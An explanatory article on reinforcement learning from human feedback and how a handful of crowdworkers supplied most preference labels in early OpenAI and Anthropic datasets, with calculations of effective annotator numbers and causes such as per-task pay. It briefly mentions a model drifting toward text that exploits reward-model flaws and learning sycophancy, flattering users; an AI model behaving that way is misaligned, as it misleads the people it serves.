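# Concentration of labelling work among a few crowdworkers and its effect on human-feedback data

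## How do human judgements become a reward signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. They use this method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The people's choices determine much of what counts as a good answer.

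People who label data in this way are called annotators. Many have been crowdworkers, whom a company hires through an online marketplace and usually pays by the task. In the few projects that disclosed the figures, a small group of annotators supplied most of the comparisons. Concentration is the degree to which this happens. Its effect on the finished model depends first on what happens to each judgement.

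The method took much of its present form in work outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, but people can recognise one. An agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person score everything it does would take far too much time. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds per choice. The researchers fitted a function to predict those choices and used its output as the agent's reward. The backflip took about an hour of human time, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than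 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The method saves this time by extending a small number of judgements, made by very few people, to everything the agent does.

### One comparison from start to finish

The best-documented example for language models is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and found that most of the detail came from a handful of early papers, with very little published afterwards on how companies chose or trained their annotators.

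*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a process that starts with a prompt, the text to which the model must respond. Most of the paper's prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had typed them into a web interface. Suppose a customer asks how to get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper. The language model, already trained on example answers written by people, produces several responses. Response A gives three short instructions, and response B is a page on the chemistry of wool. An annotator reads the responses and picks A. The result is a preference comparison, a judgement that one model response to a prompt is better than another.

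The annotator was one of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Companies buy such work from roughly three kinds of supplier. On an open marketplace, workers pick up small tasks that anyone may post. The best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid workers a few cents per task for 21 years until it closed on September 30, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). A freelance platform such as Upwork lets a company hire individuals directly, while a managed vendor such as Scale AI organises the workforce itself and delivers the labels. Projects can use more than one kind of supplier. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI hired from Upwork and from two vendors, Scale and Lionbridge.

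To speed up collection, OpenAI had each contractor rank four to nine responses to a prompt, and researchers split each ranking into pairs. One person's ranking for one prompt could therefore yield between six and 36 comparisons. In other interfaces, annotators see only two responses but rate how strongly they prefer the better one, on a scale of five, eight or nine points. Developers often reduce that rating to a win or loss before training, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

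The comparison then enters a dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual entry as the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. This format does not record who made the choice.

### Fitting the reward model

The next step is to fit a reward model, which some papers call a preference model, on preference comparisons so that it can score responses. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. To fit it, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, to relate the scores of two responses to the labeller's choice between them.

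The model gives every item a hidden positive strength. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference in Elo points between two players is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

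The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the annotator actually made:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores the three short instructions 1.2 and the page of chemistry 0.4. The sigmoid of the difference, 0.8, is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that the annotator will pick A. If the annotator does, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the annotator picks B, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts both scores to lower the loss. The adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected response, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. The same calculation runs over every comparison in the dataset, and the scores are fitted to make the average loss as small as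 possible.

Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the average score of the answers written by their annotators was zero.

### Training the language model on the scores

Now the annotators drop out of the process. For the last stage Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels at all. The language model writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. From each score the researchers subtract a penalty,

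β × log(probability of the response under the new model / its probability under the starting model)

where β sets how heavy the penalty is. It holds the language model near its starting point. Without it, the language model can drift towards text that scores well because of flaws in the reward model.

This training can have a large effect. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. Developers can also repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the improved model's answers. For its Llama 2 family of open models (2023), Meta gathered new preference data before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on text unlike its training data.

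Some leading companies still use human comparisons. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Sonnet 5, the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection". But Lambert writes that outsiders do not know the balance in the latest models between human labels and AI feedback, which consists of preference labels produced by a language model.

### An annotator's weight is a share of the data

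The reward model's loss is computed from a prompt, two responses and a choice between them. It doesn't depend on who made the choice, so the thousandth label from one person counts as much as the only label from another. An annotator's weight in the reward model is therefore roughly that person's share of the data.

In a hypothetical example, three annotators judge ten pairs, each made up of a long answer and a short one that are equally accurate. The first annotator labels eight pairs and always prefers the long answer. The other two label one pair each and prefer the short one. If the reward model can tell the answers apart only by length, its average loss is −0.8 ln P − 0.2 ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance that the long answer wins. This loss is smallest at P = 0.8, so the model scores long answers ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, higher than short ones, even though two of the three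 annotators preferred the short answer. If each annotator had counted equally, P would have been one third and short answers would have scored about 0.69 higher.

This is only roughly true, for several reasons. A real reward model can use more features than length, so it may learn one annotator's preference for long answers mainly on the kinds of prompt that annotator labelled. A label that contradicts the model's current prediction also changes the scores more than one that confirms it, as in the numbers above, so an annotator with unusual tastes has more influence per label than one who agrees with the rest. Ouyang and colleagues divided the loss by the number of pairs in a ranking, so that a ranking of nine responses doesn't outweigh a ranking of four merely because it yields more pairs. In their data, the relevant share is therefore closer to an annotator's share of prompts ranked than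 to their share of pairs.

Some developers have refined the loss without accounting for who gave each label. Christiano and colleagues assumed that every annotator has the same 10% chance of answering at random, which keeps a single mistake from distorting the scores. Meta asked annotators how much better the chosen response was and, as Chalkidis recounts, added a margin to the loss so that clearer preferences produced wider gaps in score.

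When labellers' identities are used at all, it is usually before training. For the OpenAI experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI had a few trusted annotators label a set of benchmark items. It then mixed those items into the freelancers' work, kept a running estimate of each person's performance, and discarded data from low-quality workers. This filters workers by quality, as the trusted annotators defined it, but doesn't limit how many labels each one contributes, so a prolific worker who passes still has more weight in the data.

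### Writing prompts and judging responses

Some annotators only judge responses, while others also write the prompts, and concentration affects judgements and prompts differently. Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* wrote a prompt and then chose between responses from two variants of the model. Chalkidis reports that in Anthropic's early project, crowdworkers held whole conversations with the model, which continued at each turn from the response they chose. At OpenAI, customers wrote most of the prompts and contractors judged the responses, although contractors wrote the prompts for the very first InstructGPT models because customers rarely sent instruction-like requests to GPT-3.

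If a few people supply most of the judgements, the scores lean towards their idea of a good answer. If a few people supply most of the prompts, the data covers fewer topics, and a reward model fitted mainly to one person's questions about gardening and television has little to go on when somebody asks about tax. When the same few people do both jobs, these effects are hard to separate. If only the person who asked the gardening questions rated the answers, nobody can work out later whether a high score reflects what makes a good gardening answer or that person's own preferences.

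Ouyang and colleagues accepted at most 200 prompts from each customer account and split the data so that no customer in the training set appeared in the validation or test sets. The cap did not apply to the contractors who ranked responses.

When one person writes a prompt and another judges the responses, the judge has to guess what the writer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors may have guessed wrong. When the same person does both, the risk is sycophancy, in which a model learns to flatter users and agree with them, because a person who has put an opinion into a prompt may prefer the response that shares it. Lambert lists the choice between these arrangements as an open question in data collection. He adds that conversations of several turns are hardly practical unless the writer can also judge, since each turn has to wait until a response is chosen.

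### One label per pair

The last feature of the pipeline that matters for concentration is that two people seldom judge the same item. Ouyang and colleagues write that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". In the 2019 experiments, 5% of the queries were each answered by five different annotators. In *Position*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator for each item or collapse several labels into one.

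This hides substantial disagreement. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that did collect several labels per item. In that analysis, more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases looked like plain error.

Each label records only which answer one person preferred, but this need not do much harm if the labels come from many people. Suppose 60% of people would prefer the shorter of two answers. If hundreds of people judge hundreds of similar pairs, about 60% of the labels will favour the shorter answer, and the Bradley-Terry fit will estimate a probability near 0.6 that it is preferred. If one annotator who consistently prefers short answers judges all of those pairs, the labels are unanimous and the estimate moves towards 1. The dataset then contains no labels from people who prefer longer answers.

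Checking a finished dataset for the effects of concentrated labelling requires several labels per item and a record of who gave each one, and few datasets have both. *Whose Gold?* (2026), a study of disagreement between groups of annotators, tried four datasets and could use only two. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 came with averaged scores and no annotator identities, although Xu and colleagues report that a later update added the individual annotations. MultiPref, one of the two usable datasets, has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) also used MultiPref in its experiments, but kept only one of the four labels, chosen at random, for each training comparison "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

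## How concentrated is the work in the datasets that have been measured?

Measuring concentration requires only the number of labels each annotator supplied, or a summary of those counts, which is much less information than checking its effects requires. The usual summary is the top-k share, the fraction of all labels that the k most prolific annotators supplied.

The best-known figures come from three papers published in 2021 and 2022, and describe how OpenAI and Anthropic collected data at that time. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports how work was divided among the people who produced data for an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the division of work for the comparisons used to train Anthropic's early assistant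 models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports it for Anthropic's red-team attacks, which are conversations in which people try to make a model produce harmful output.

A fourth set of figures comes from the comparisons behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which OpenAI released with a code identifying each worker. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) and *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) reused these comparisons to study how to adapt models to individual people, and both published counts from which shares of the work can be calculated.

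| Dataset | Year | Number of annotators | Top share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summarisation, training data | 2020 | more than 40 | top 5: at least 29% | about 93,000 comparisons |
| OpenAI summarisation, part of the evaluation data | 2020 | more than 40 | 10 workers: 30%; 40 workers: 80% | 16,294 comparisons |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 2021 | 56 | top 5: about 50% | 6,209 demonstrations and 21,548 comparisons together |
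| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 2022 | more than 20 | roughly 20 workers: about 80% | all data at the time Anthropic screened its workers |
| Anthropic red-team | 2022 | 324 | about 50 workers: about 80% | 38,961 attacks, each a whole conversation |

### What each share covers

The shares do not all cover the same kind of work. In WebGPT, contractors used a simplified web browser to research and write answers, which the paper calls demonstrations, and also compared pairs of answers that models had written. The top five's 50% share covers both jobs, so their share of the comparisons alone, which trained the reward model, could have been higher or lower.

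Demonstrations took about 15 minutes each and comparisons about 10, so the whole collection took roughly 5,100 hours. If the top five contractors did the same mix of tasks as everyone else, they worked about 510 hours each, or thirteen 40-hour weeks. Many of the other 51 probably did very little. Nakano and colleagues sent a survey three times to every contractor who had completed at least 32 tasks, and received 41 responses in total, or about 14 per round.

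The helpful-and-harmless figure was measured before data collection ended. Bai and colleagues did not want to review everyone's work, so they picked out the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who "together accounted for about 80%" of the data. They continued with a selected list of Mechanical Turk workers and also hired people through Upwork, so the final share of those 20 could have been higher or lower.

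The paper contains a second 80% figure that is easy to confuse with the first. Mechanical Turk workers as a group supplied about 80% of the datasets, and the rest came from Upwork. This figure compares the two platforms and doesn't measure how the work was divided among individual workers.

The datasets in the paper contain about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. If the 20 workers had kept their 80% share to the end, each would have made about 6,500 comparisons over about 1,600 conversations, and written the messages in those conversations. Bai and colleagues let workers use their own idea of what was helpful or harmful, and hoped that the diversity of the data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light quality control, but only 20 people supplied most of the data.

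In the red-team data, the unit is an attack, usually a conversation of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two responses and picked the more harmful one. Based on the published figures, the 50 or so most active workers made about 620 attacks each, and the remaining 274 made about 28 each. The most active workers' 80% share counts conversations, so their share of comparisons would differ if they tended to have longer or shorter ones. The 80% applies to all 38,961 attacks, but only the 17,739 against one version of the largest model were used to train the reward model for harmlessness.

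The two Anthropic figures also come from overlapping datasets, since Ganguli and colleagues write that the earlier paper described the models trained on their red-team data. Anthropic hired workers for both through the same two platforms. The figures are better read as two measurements of one collection effort than as separate evidence that annotation is always concentrated.

For its experiments, *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* kept the five workers who had made the most comparisons in the summarisation training data. The least active of the five had made 5,373, so together they made at least 26,865. The training data that OpenAI released holds about 93,000 comparisons, which gives a top-5 share of at least about 29%.

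*Personalized Language Modeling* covers a narrower set of data, keeping only comparisons between summaries from one type of model. The ten most active workers made 23,299 training comparisons, 61% of the 38,065 made by the 40 most active. In the evaluation data, the same ten made only 38% of the 40 workers' comparisons, so a share measured on one part of a project's data may not hold for the rest.

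### Putting the datasets on one scale

The share of work done by the k most active workers is simple to report but hard to compare across datasets, because k varies between papers. For example, it is unclear whether a dataset in which five of 56 people did half the work is more concentrated than one in which 50 of 324 did 80%. Two other measures use the whole distribution of work across workers.

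The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference in label count between two annotators, divided by twice the average count. It is 0 when everyone labels the same amount and approaches 1 when one person in a large pool does everything. If workers fall into two tiers and everyone within a tier labels the same amount, the coefficient equals the top tier's share of the labels minus its share of the people. This gives 0.50 − 5/56, or 0.41, for WebGPT and 0.80 − 50/324, or 0.65, for the red-team data. These are minimum values, because differences within a tier would raise them.

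By this measure, the red-team data is the more unequal of the two. But the Gini coefficient measures inequality among the people who took part and ignores how many there were. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback* sampled exactly 5,373 comparisons from each of its five workers to make their shares equal, so its training set has a Gini coefficient of 0 although it contains the judgements of only five people. Conversely, adding a hundred workers who each made one attack would raise the red-team data's coefficient while barely changing the data.

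For the training of a reward model, the more useful measure is the effective number of annotators, the number of equally active people who would give the same concentration. If p₁ is the first annotator's share of the labels, p₂ the second's, and so on, then

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the dataset, with replacement, came from the same person. If ten annotators each supply a tenth of the labels, the chance is one in ten and the effective number is ten. If one of them supplies 91% and the other nine supply 1% each, the chance is about 0.83 and the effective number is 1.2.

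The published shares don't include each person's count, so nobody can calculate the exact value from them. They do set a ceiling. Suppose the top k people supply a share S of the labels and the remaining m people supply the rest, with equal shares inside each tier. Then

sum of squared shares = S²/k + (1 − S)²/m

For WebGPT, the sum of squared shares is 0.5²/5 + 0.5²/51, or about 0.055, so the effective number of workers is about 18 out of 56. For the red-team data, the sum is 0.8²/50 + 0.2²/274, or about 0.013, and the effective number is about 77 out of 324.

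For the helpful-and-harmless data, the top tier contributes 0.8²/20, or 0.032, to the sum. The second term depends on how many other people worked on the data, but it can only increase the sum. The effective number is therefore at most 1/0.032, or about 31, however many people made the remaining 20% of the comparisons.

These are upper bounds because equal shares within each tier give the smallest possible sum of squares, and any unevenness makes the sum larger. If one of WebGPT's top five had supplied 30% of the data and the other four 5% each, the top-5 share would still be 50%, but the effective number would fall from 18 to below 10. The bounds also depend on rounded inputs. If "about 80%" in the helpful-and-harmless data could mean 75% to 85%, the upper bound would range from 36 down to 28.

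The same method gives ceilings of about 60 effective annotators for the summarisation training data and about 57 for the slice of its evaluation data. Both ceilings are loose, especially the first, which uses the counts of only five workers. Where only the number of workers is known, that number is the ceiling, so the roughly 40 contractors who worked on InstructGPT count as at most about 40 effective annotators.

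Workers outside the most active group add little to the effective number. If the 50 most active red-team workers had made all the attacks in equal shares, the effective number would have been 50. The other 274 people raised it above that by at most 27. Recruiting many people therefore does not guarantee a large effective number if most of them leave after a few tasks.

### Later public datasets

Several newer preference datasets involved far more people, though the published figures for them are mostly averages. MultiPref contains 41,844 labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) reports 227 annotators, or about 184 labels each, while *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 189 annotators with about 225 examples each. Whichever count is right, the effective number of annotators must be lower, because the work was uneven. Huang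 and colleagues also found a tail of annotators with very low estimated reliability, and traced these scores mainly to people who had labelled too few examples for a stable estimate.

Using only part of a dataset can make the work more concentrated. For the *ResponseRank* experiments, researchers built smaller training sets from MultiPref by adding annotators one at a time, each with all of their sampled comparisons, until the set reached its target size. They did this to avoid having annotators with only one or two comparisons, which they considered unrealistic. A tenth of the data then comes from about 23 people, whereas a random tenth of the comparisons would have included many more.

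HelpSteer2 had roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, who labelled an average of about 75 examples each, according to *Diverging Preferences*. This average doesn't rule out heavy concentration. If 20 people had labelled 3,000 examples each and the other 980 about 15 each, the average would be the same, but the top 20 would have done 80% of the work.

The dataset used by Huang and colleagues has no annotator identifiers that would show how the work was divided. They list six annotators, but these are positions in each item's list of ratings, used as stand-ins for people. Any number of crowdworkers may have filled the first position. They add that many open preference datasets come without annotator identities, so outsiders can't work out each worker's share of the labelling in those either.

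OpenAssistant is a community project in which members of the public wrote and rated conversations in 35 languages, producing 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that "a small number of power users" contributed a significant proportion of the dataset. Contributions were therefore uneven, but this description doesn't give the share contributed by the k most active people or separate those who wrote many messages from those who rated many.

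Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public log of 1,799,991 votes cast between April 2023 and August 2024. As a check, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of voters and recalculated their estimates. The estimates varied less than when they resampled whole families of related models, which makes it unlikely that a handful of heavy voters produced the findings. The check doesn't measure how evenly the votes were spread, so a few people could still have cast a large share of them.

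Contributions are also uneven among unpaid annotators labelling data for purposes other than training a reward model. The 170 volunteers who labelled *Hotter and Colder*, a set of Icelandic blog comments (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025), made 113.7 annotations each on average, but the median was 27.5, so the less active half made at most about 12% of the total.

### How little developers now disclose

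The developers' papers in the table all date from 2022 or earlier. Chalkidis compared what developers disclosed then and later by grading each model family's documentation on ten questions, from 0 for no information to 4 for a complete account. Only the early GPT, Claude and Llama projects disclosed high-quality information, and disclosure in all three families then declined sharply or stopped.

Chalkidis found no further information on how OpenAI hired or selected annotators from GPT-4 onwards. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Its report describes tests of annotators' reading, writing and judgement, although these may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers. It doesn't give the number of annotators or their demographics. Chalkidis found no information on hiring for Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen.

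Xu and colleagues cite this review for the claim that after 2022 major models "virtually stopped reporting on annotator backgrounds or training practices". Chalkidis dates the change slightly later, counting Llama 2 among the fuller accounts from 2022 and 2023. Even good disclosure rarely covered concentration. The ten questions include how many people took part but not how the work was divided among them, so a company could have answered them all completely without revealing that five people had done half of it.

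Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline. Companies may want to protect a competitive advantage. Their reports now focus on reasoning and other new abilities, and there may be little new to say about a method that has hardly changed. AI feedback and other model-generated data have also replaced much of the human data. The latest reports in the review, on GPT-5 and Claude 4, don't explain how the developers use human labels, or whether they still train on them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for choices such as how many annotators to hire and whether they should represent the wider population.

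Whether today's commercial data is as concentrated as the data of 2021 and 2022 is therefore unknown. Larger datasets make it harder for a few people to do most of the work. At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, someone working 2,000 hours a year would make 12,000 comparisons, so 20 such people would need almost five years to supply 80% of a dataset the size of Llama 2's. But WebGPT's comparisons took unusually long because annotators had to check claims against references. At one minute each, the same 20 people would finish in less than six months. And if models now generate most of the training data, as Meta reported for Llama 3, the part that people still produce may again be small enough for a few of them to supply.

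## Why does the work end up with a few people?

An annotator's total output is hours worked per week, times comparisons per hour, times weeks spent on the project. People differ in all three, and because the three multiply, modest differences in each can produce very large differences in the total. Developers then widen the gap by how they recruit, pay and keep people. Anthropic also recruited from a marketplace where a small minority already did most of the work.

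### An uneven marketplace

On Mechanical Turk, workers took tasks first come, first served, as Moss and Litman explain in *The Superworker Sampling Bias on Mechanical Turk*. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) measured how unevenly tasks were divided among workers, using records from TurkPrime, a service through which researchers had run more than 100,000 studies. The most active 5.7% of workers did 42.2% of the tasks, and the most active 11.3% did nearly two-thirds. The 72.4% of workers who had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks did 12.3%. These were mostly research studies, so the figures describe the workforce that AI developers drew on, not their labelling projects.

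Robinson and colleagues offer three explanations. The most active workers may spend more time on the site because they depend on the income. They may use software that finds and claims good tasks before others see them. Or requesters may exclude newcomers, since many accept only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rating, and close to 35% of workers had completed fewer than 100.

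They think the third explanation matters most, but their figures suggest that it cannot be the only one. Even if the 35% did no tasks, the most active workers would make up 8.8% of the remaining workers and would still have done 42.2% of the work. Moss and Litman, who co-wrote the paper, add that the share of very active workers in a study rose with pay. Strict entry rules and good pay both attract these workers, and Anthropic used both.

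Another study found very uneven participation even though it limited how much each person could do. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a 30-second survey worth five cents every 15 minutes for 28 months. Each worker could answer once every 30 days, so nobody could supply more than about 28 of the 84,511 responses. The researchers used how often people came back to estimate how workers' chances of taking part were distributed. They don't report what share the most active workers contributed, but under the fitted distribution the 10% of workers most likely to take part would account for about 54% of participation. That figure partly reflects how long people stayed, because the fit assumes everyone was present throughout, while the researchers estimate that half of the workers left within about 400 days.

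By one estimate, the platform had at least 100,000 workers, of whom only about 2,450 were available at any one time. A batch of tasks therefore reached a small part of the workforce, and the people online most often had the most chances to take the work.

Labelling projects do not always set a limit like the survey's. OpenAI's cap on customers' prompts, for instance, did not cover its contractors. Without a cap, one person can do a very large number of tasks. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers’ Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, by Hara, Adams and colleagues, used logs from a browser extension that 2,676 workers had installed. One of them did 107,432 tasks in a little over two years, while 135 did only one.

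### How Anthropic chose its workers

To collect conversations with its models, Anthropic first invited US-based Mechanical Turk workers with the "Masters" qualification, which Amazon gave to people with strong records. Bai and colleagues had also tried the platform's general and international workforce. Their spot checks suggested that those workers' data was considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically.

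Next, the researchers assessed only the 20 or so most prolific workers. They judged them mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not check whether the workers had picked the better response. They assumed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be better judges of the answers. They put those who passed on a list of "select" workers and banned a small number whose work was very poor.

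The select workers then joined a Slack channel, where Anthropic's researchers announced tasks and discussed difficult cases with them every day. The workers also reported bugs there, and when they pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, Anthropic raised the pay for tasks that used it. Finally, the researchers hired people through Upwork after similarly light vetting. They ended up with around 30 select workers, about half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, who regularly received high-priority tasks. A larger group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly, mostly on red-team tasks. Anthropic surveyed both groups about their backgrounds, and 28 select workers and 115 others answered.

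This process turned an early difference in activity into a lasting one. The researchers reviewed only prolific workers' conversations, and only workers who passed the review could get steady work. An equally careful worker with only ten conversations would probably have gone unnoticed.

The researchers had reason to stay with workers they knew, because they had no good way to check a stranger's labels. They had tried asking workers to rate one another's choices, but workers who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because the better response was less obvious. Workers' skill as reviewers was also a poor measure, because it matched poorly with the researchers' own checks of those workers' conversations.

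The result fits poorly with the researchers' hope that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light checking. Selecting workers for varied conversations may well have kept the topics diverse. But the wisdom of the crowd depends on many people judging independently, so that their quirks cancel out, whereas Anthropic gave its priority work to about 30 people who discussed difficult cases with one another and with the researchers.

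### Paying by the task and by the hour

Anthropic's two platforms offer a rough test of whether the form of pay matters. Upwork made it easy to pay by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers earned a fixed amount per task. The select group was split about evenly between the platforms, yet in a typical week the Mechanical Turk workers made 80–85% of its comparisons, or between four and six times as many each, on average, as the Upwork workers. Even if the work was spread evenly within each half, the effective number of annotators among the 30 was at most 22.

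Bai and colleagues attribute the concentration to Mechanical Turk workers, who tended to opt in to more work, and to payment by the task, which encouraged quicker conversations. The published figures do not separate the effect of longer hours from that of faster work. People who choose different platforms may also differ in how much work they want, so comparing platforms does not isolate the effect of paying by the task.

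Paying by the task can also lead faster workers to work longer hours. If a task pays $2, someone who finishes six an hour earns $12, while someone who finishes 12 earns $24 and so has more reason to work another hour. Under hourly pay, both would earn the same, so speed would not give either of them a reason to keep working.

Labelling work can also become concentrated when workers are paid by the hour rather than by the task. Nakano and colleagues paid WebGPT's contractors by the hour, and five of the 56 supplied about half of the data.

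### The cost of bringing in another person

Labelling for WebGPT took a long time to learn. OpenAI gave contractors a video and a detailed instruction document. The full procedure for comparing two answers had seven steps, including rating the trustworthiness of each answer's sources and marking how well each claim was supported. New contractors did a paid trial of a few hours, and researchers checked their work by hand. Some contractors left during the trial or soon afterwards.

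The researchers also judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller to monitor agreement. At ten minutes per comparison, the set takes each labeller about 17 hours. The developer pays for those hours whether the labeller goes on to make 50 comparisons or 1,000, so it gets more new labels for its money from a few people who stay than from many who leave quickly.

When onboarding is unpaid, workers also average more per hour the longer they work. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, the writer circe describes a friend, a mathematics and philosophy student, who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, but he first had to complete two hours of unpaid onboarding. At that rate, someone who did one hour of paid work would average about $17 an hour including the onboarding, while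 someone who did 100 hours would average about $49. This gives people who want only a few hours of work a good reason not to start.

The shortage of qualified people narrows the pool further. WebGPT's contractors generally had at least an undergraduate degree. On Outlier, other mathematicians had to approve every problem that circe's friend wrote, and about half of the tasks workers received were reviews of this kind, so the same scarce group both wrote the material and decided what to keep. Strict screening can leave a small number of people to do all the work in a field with few specialists, whereas a vendor with enough applicants can reject nearly all of them and still hire thousands.

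### How ordinary differences add up

A simple model shows how large the differences between people need to be. Output is the product of weekly hours, speed and length of stay, so the logarithm of output is the sum of the three logarithms. A sum of several independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Output itself is then roughly lognormal, which means that most people do little and a few do a great deal. The share of the work done by the most productive fraction of people is

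share = Φ(σ − z)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output, z is the cut-off that the chosen fraction of a standard normal distribution lies above, and Φ gives the proportion of that distribution below a value.

In Anthropic's red-team data, about 15% of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. For the top 15%, z is 1.04, and Φ equals 0.80 at 0.84, so σ must be 1.04 + 0.84, or 1.88. If the three factors are independent and vary equally, each needs a log standard deviation of 1.88/√3, or about 1.08. About two-thirds of people would then fall between roughly a third and three times the typical value on each factor.

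Suppose a typical annotator works four hours a week, makes six comparisons an hour and stays for five weeks, making 120 comparisons in total. Suppose also that someone one standard deviation higher on all three measures works 12 hours a week, makes 18 comparisons an hour and stays for 15 weeks. That person makes 3,240 comparisons, or 27 times as many, while still working part-time.

The logs that Hara and colleagues collected allow a rough check of the model's σ of 1.88. In a lognormal distribution, the mean divided by the median equals e^(σ²/2). The workers did a mean of 1,302 tasks and a median of 128.5, which gives a σ of 2.15. An estimate from the mean and the standard deviation gives 1.63. The two estimates differ, so the distribution is not exactly lognormal, but the model's value lies between them.

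The same logs suggest that differences in time worked mattered much more than differences in speed. Workers spent a mean of 54 hours on tasks and a median of 6.14, which gives a log standard deviation (σ) of 2.09 for time. If time and speed were independent, a σ of only about 0.5 for speed would explain the rest of the variation in how much work people did. The logs cover many kinds of task and only workers who chose to install the extension, so this split may not hold for preference comparisons.

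Removing one cause would not spread the work evenly. If everybody stayed for the same length of time and the other two factors still varied threefold, the top 15% of workers would do 69% of the work instead of 80%. If only one factor varied, they would still do about 52%. The factors may also rise together when workers are paid by the task, in which case less variation in each would produce the 80% share. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, a little over twofold would be enough.

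The model fits the most active workers less well. With a σ of 1.88, the most active 5.7% of workers would do about 62% of the tasks, compared with the 42.2% that Robinson and colleagues found on Mechanical Turk. One likely reason is that there is a limit to how many hours anyone can work.

### Expert vendors in 2025 and 2026

Several of these causes still apply after the move from open marketplaces to companies that hire specialists. Screening has become stricter. Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, claims to accept only 1–2% of applicants, according to a 2026 report by the Turkish news site Bianet.

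Being available at the right moment also still matters, so people who can afford to wait without pay get more of the work. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, under the name Victoria, who had joined a project for a leading AI lab through one of these vendors. After the client tripled the project's workforce, new tasks disappeared within seconds. Her paid time fell from 20 hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, while she refreshed the page without pay. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union Communications Workers of America and its partner TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid when there were none.

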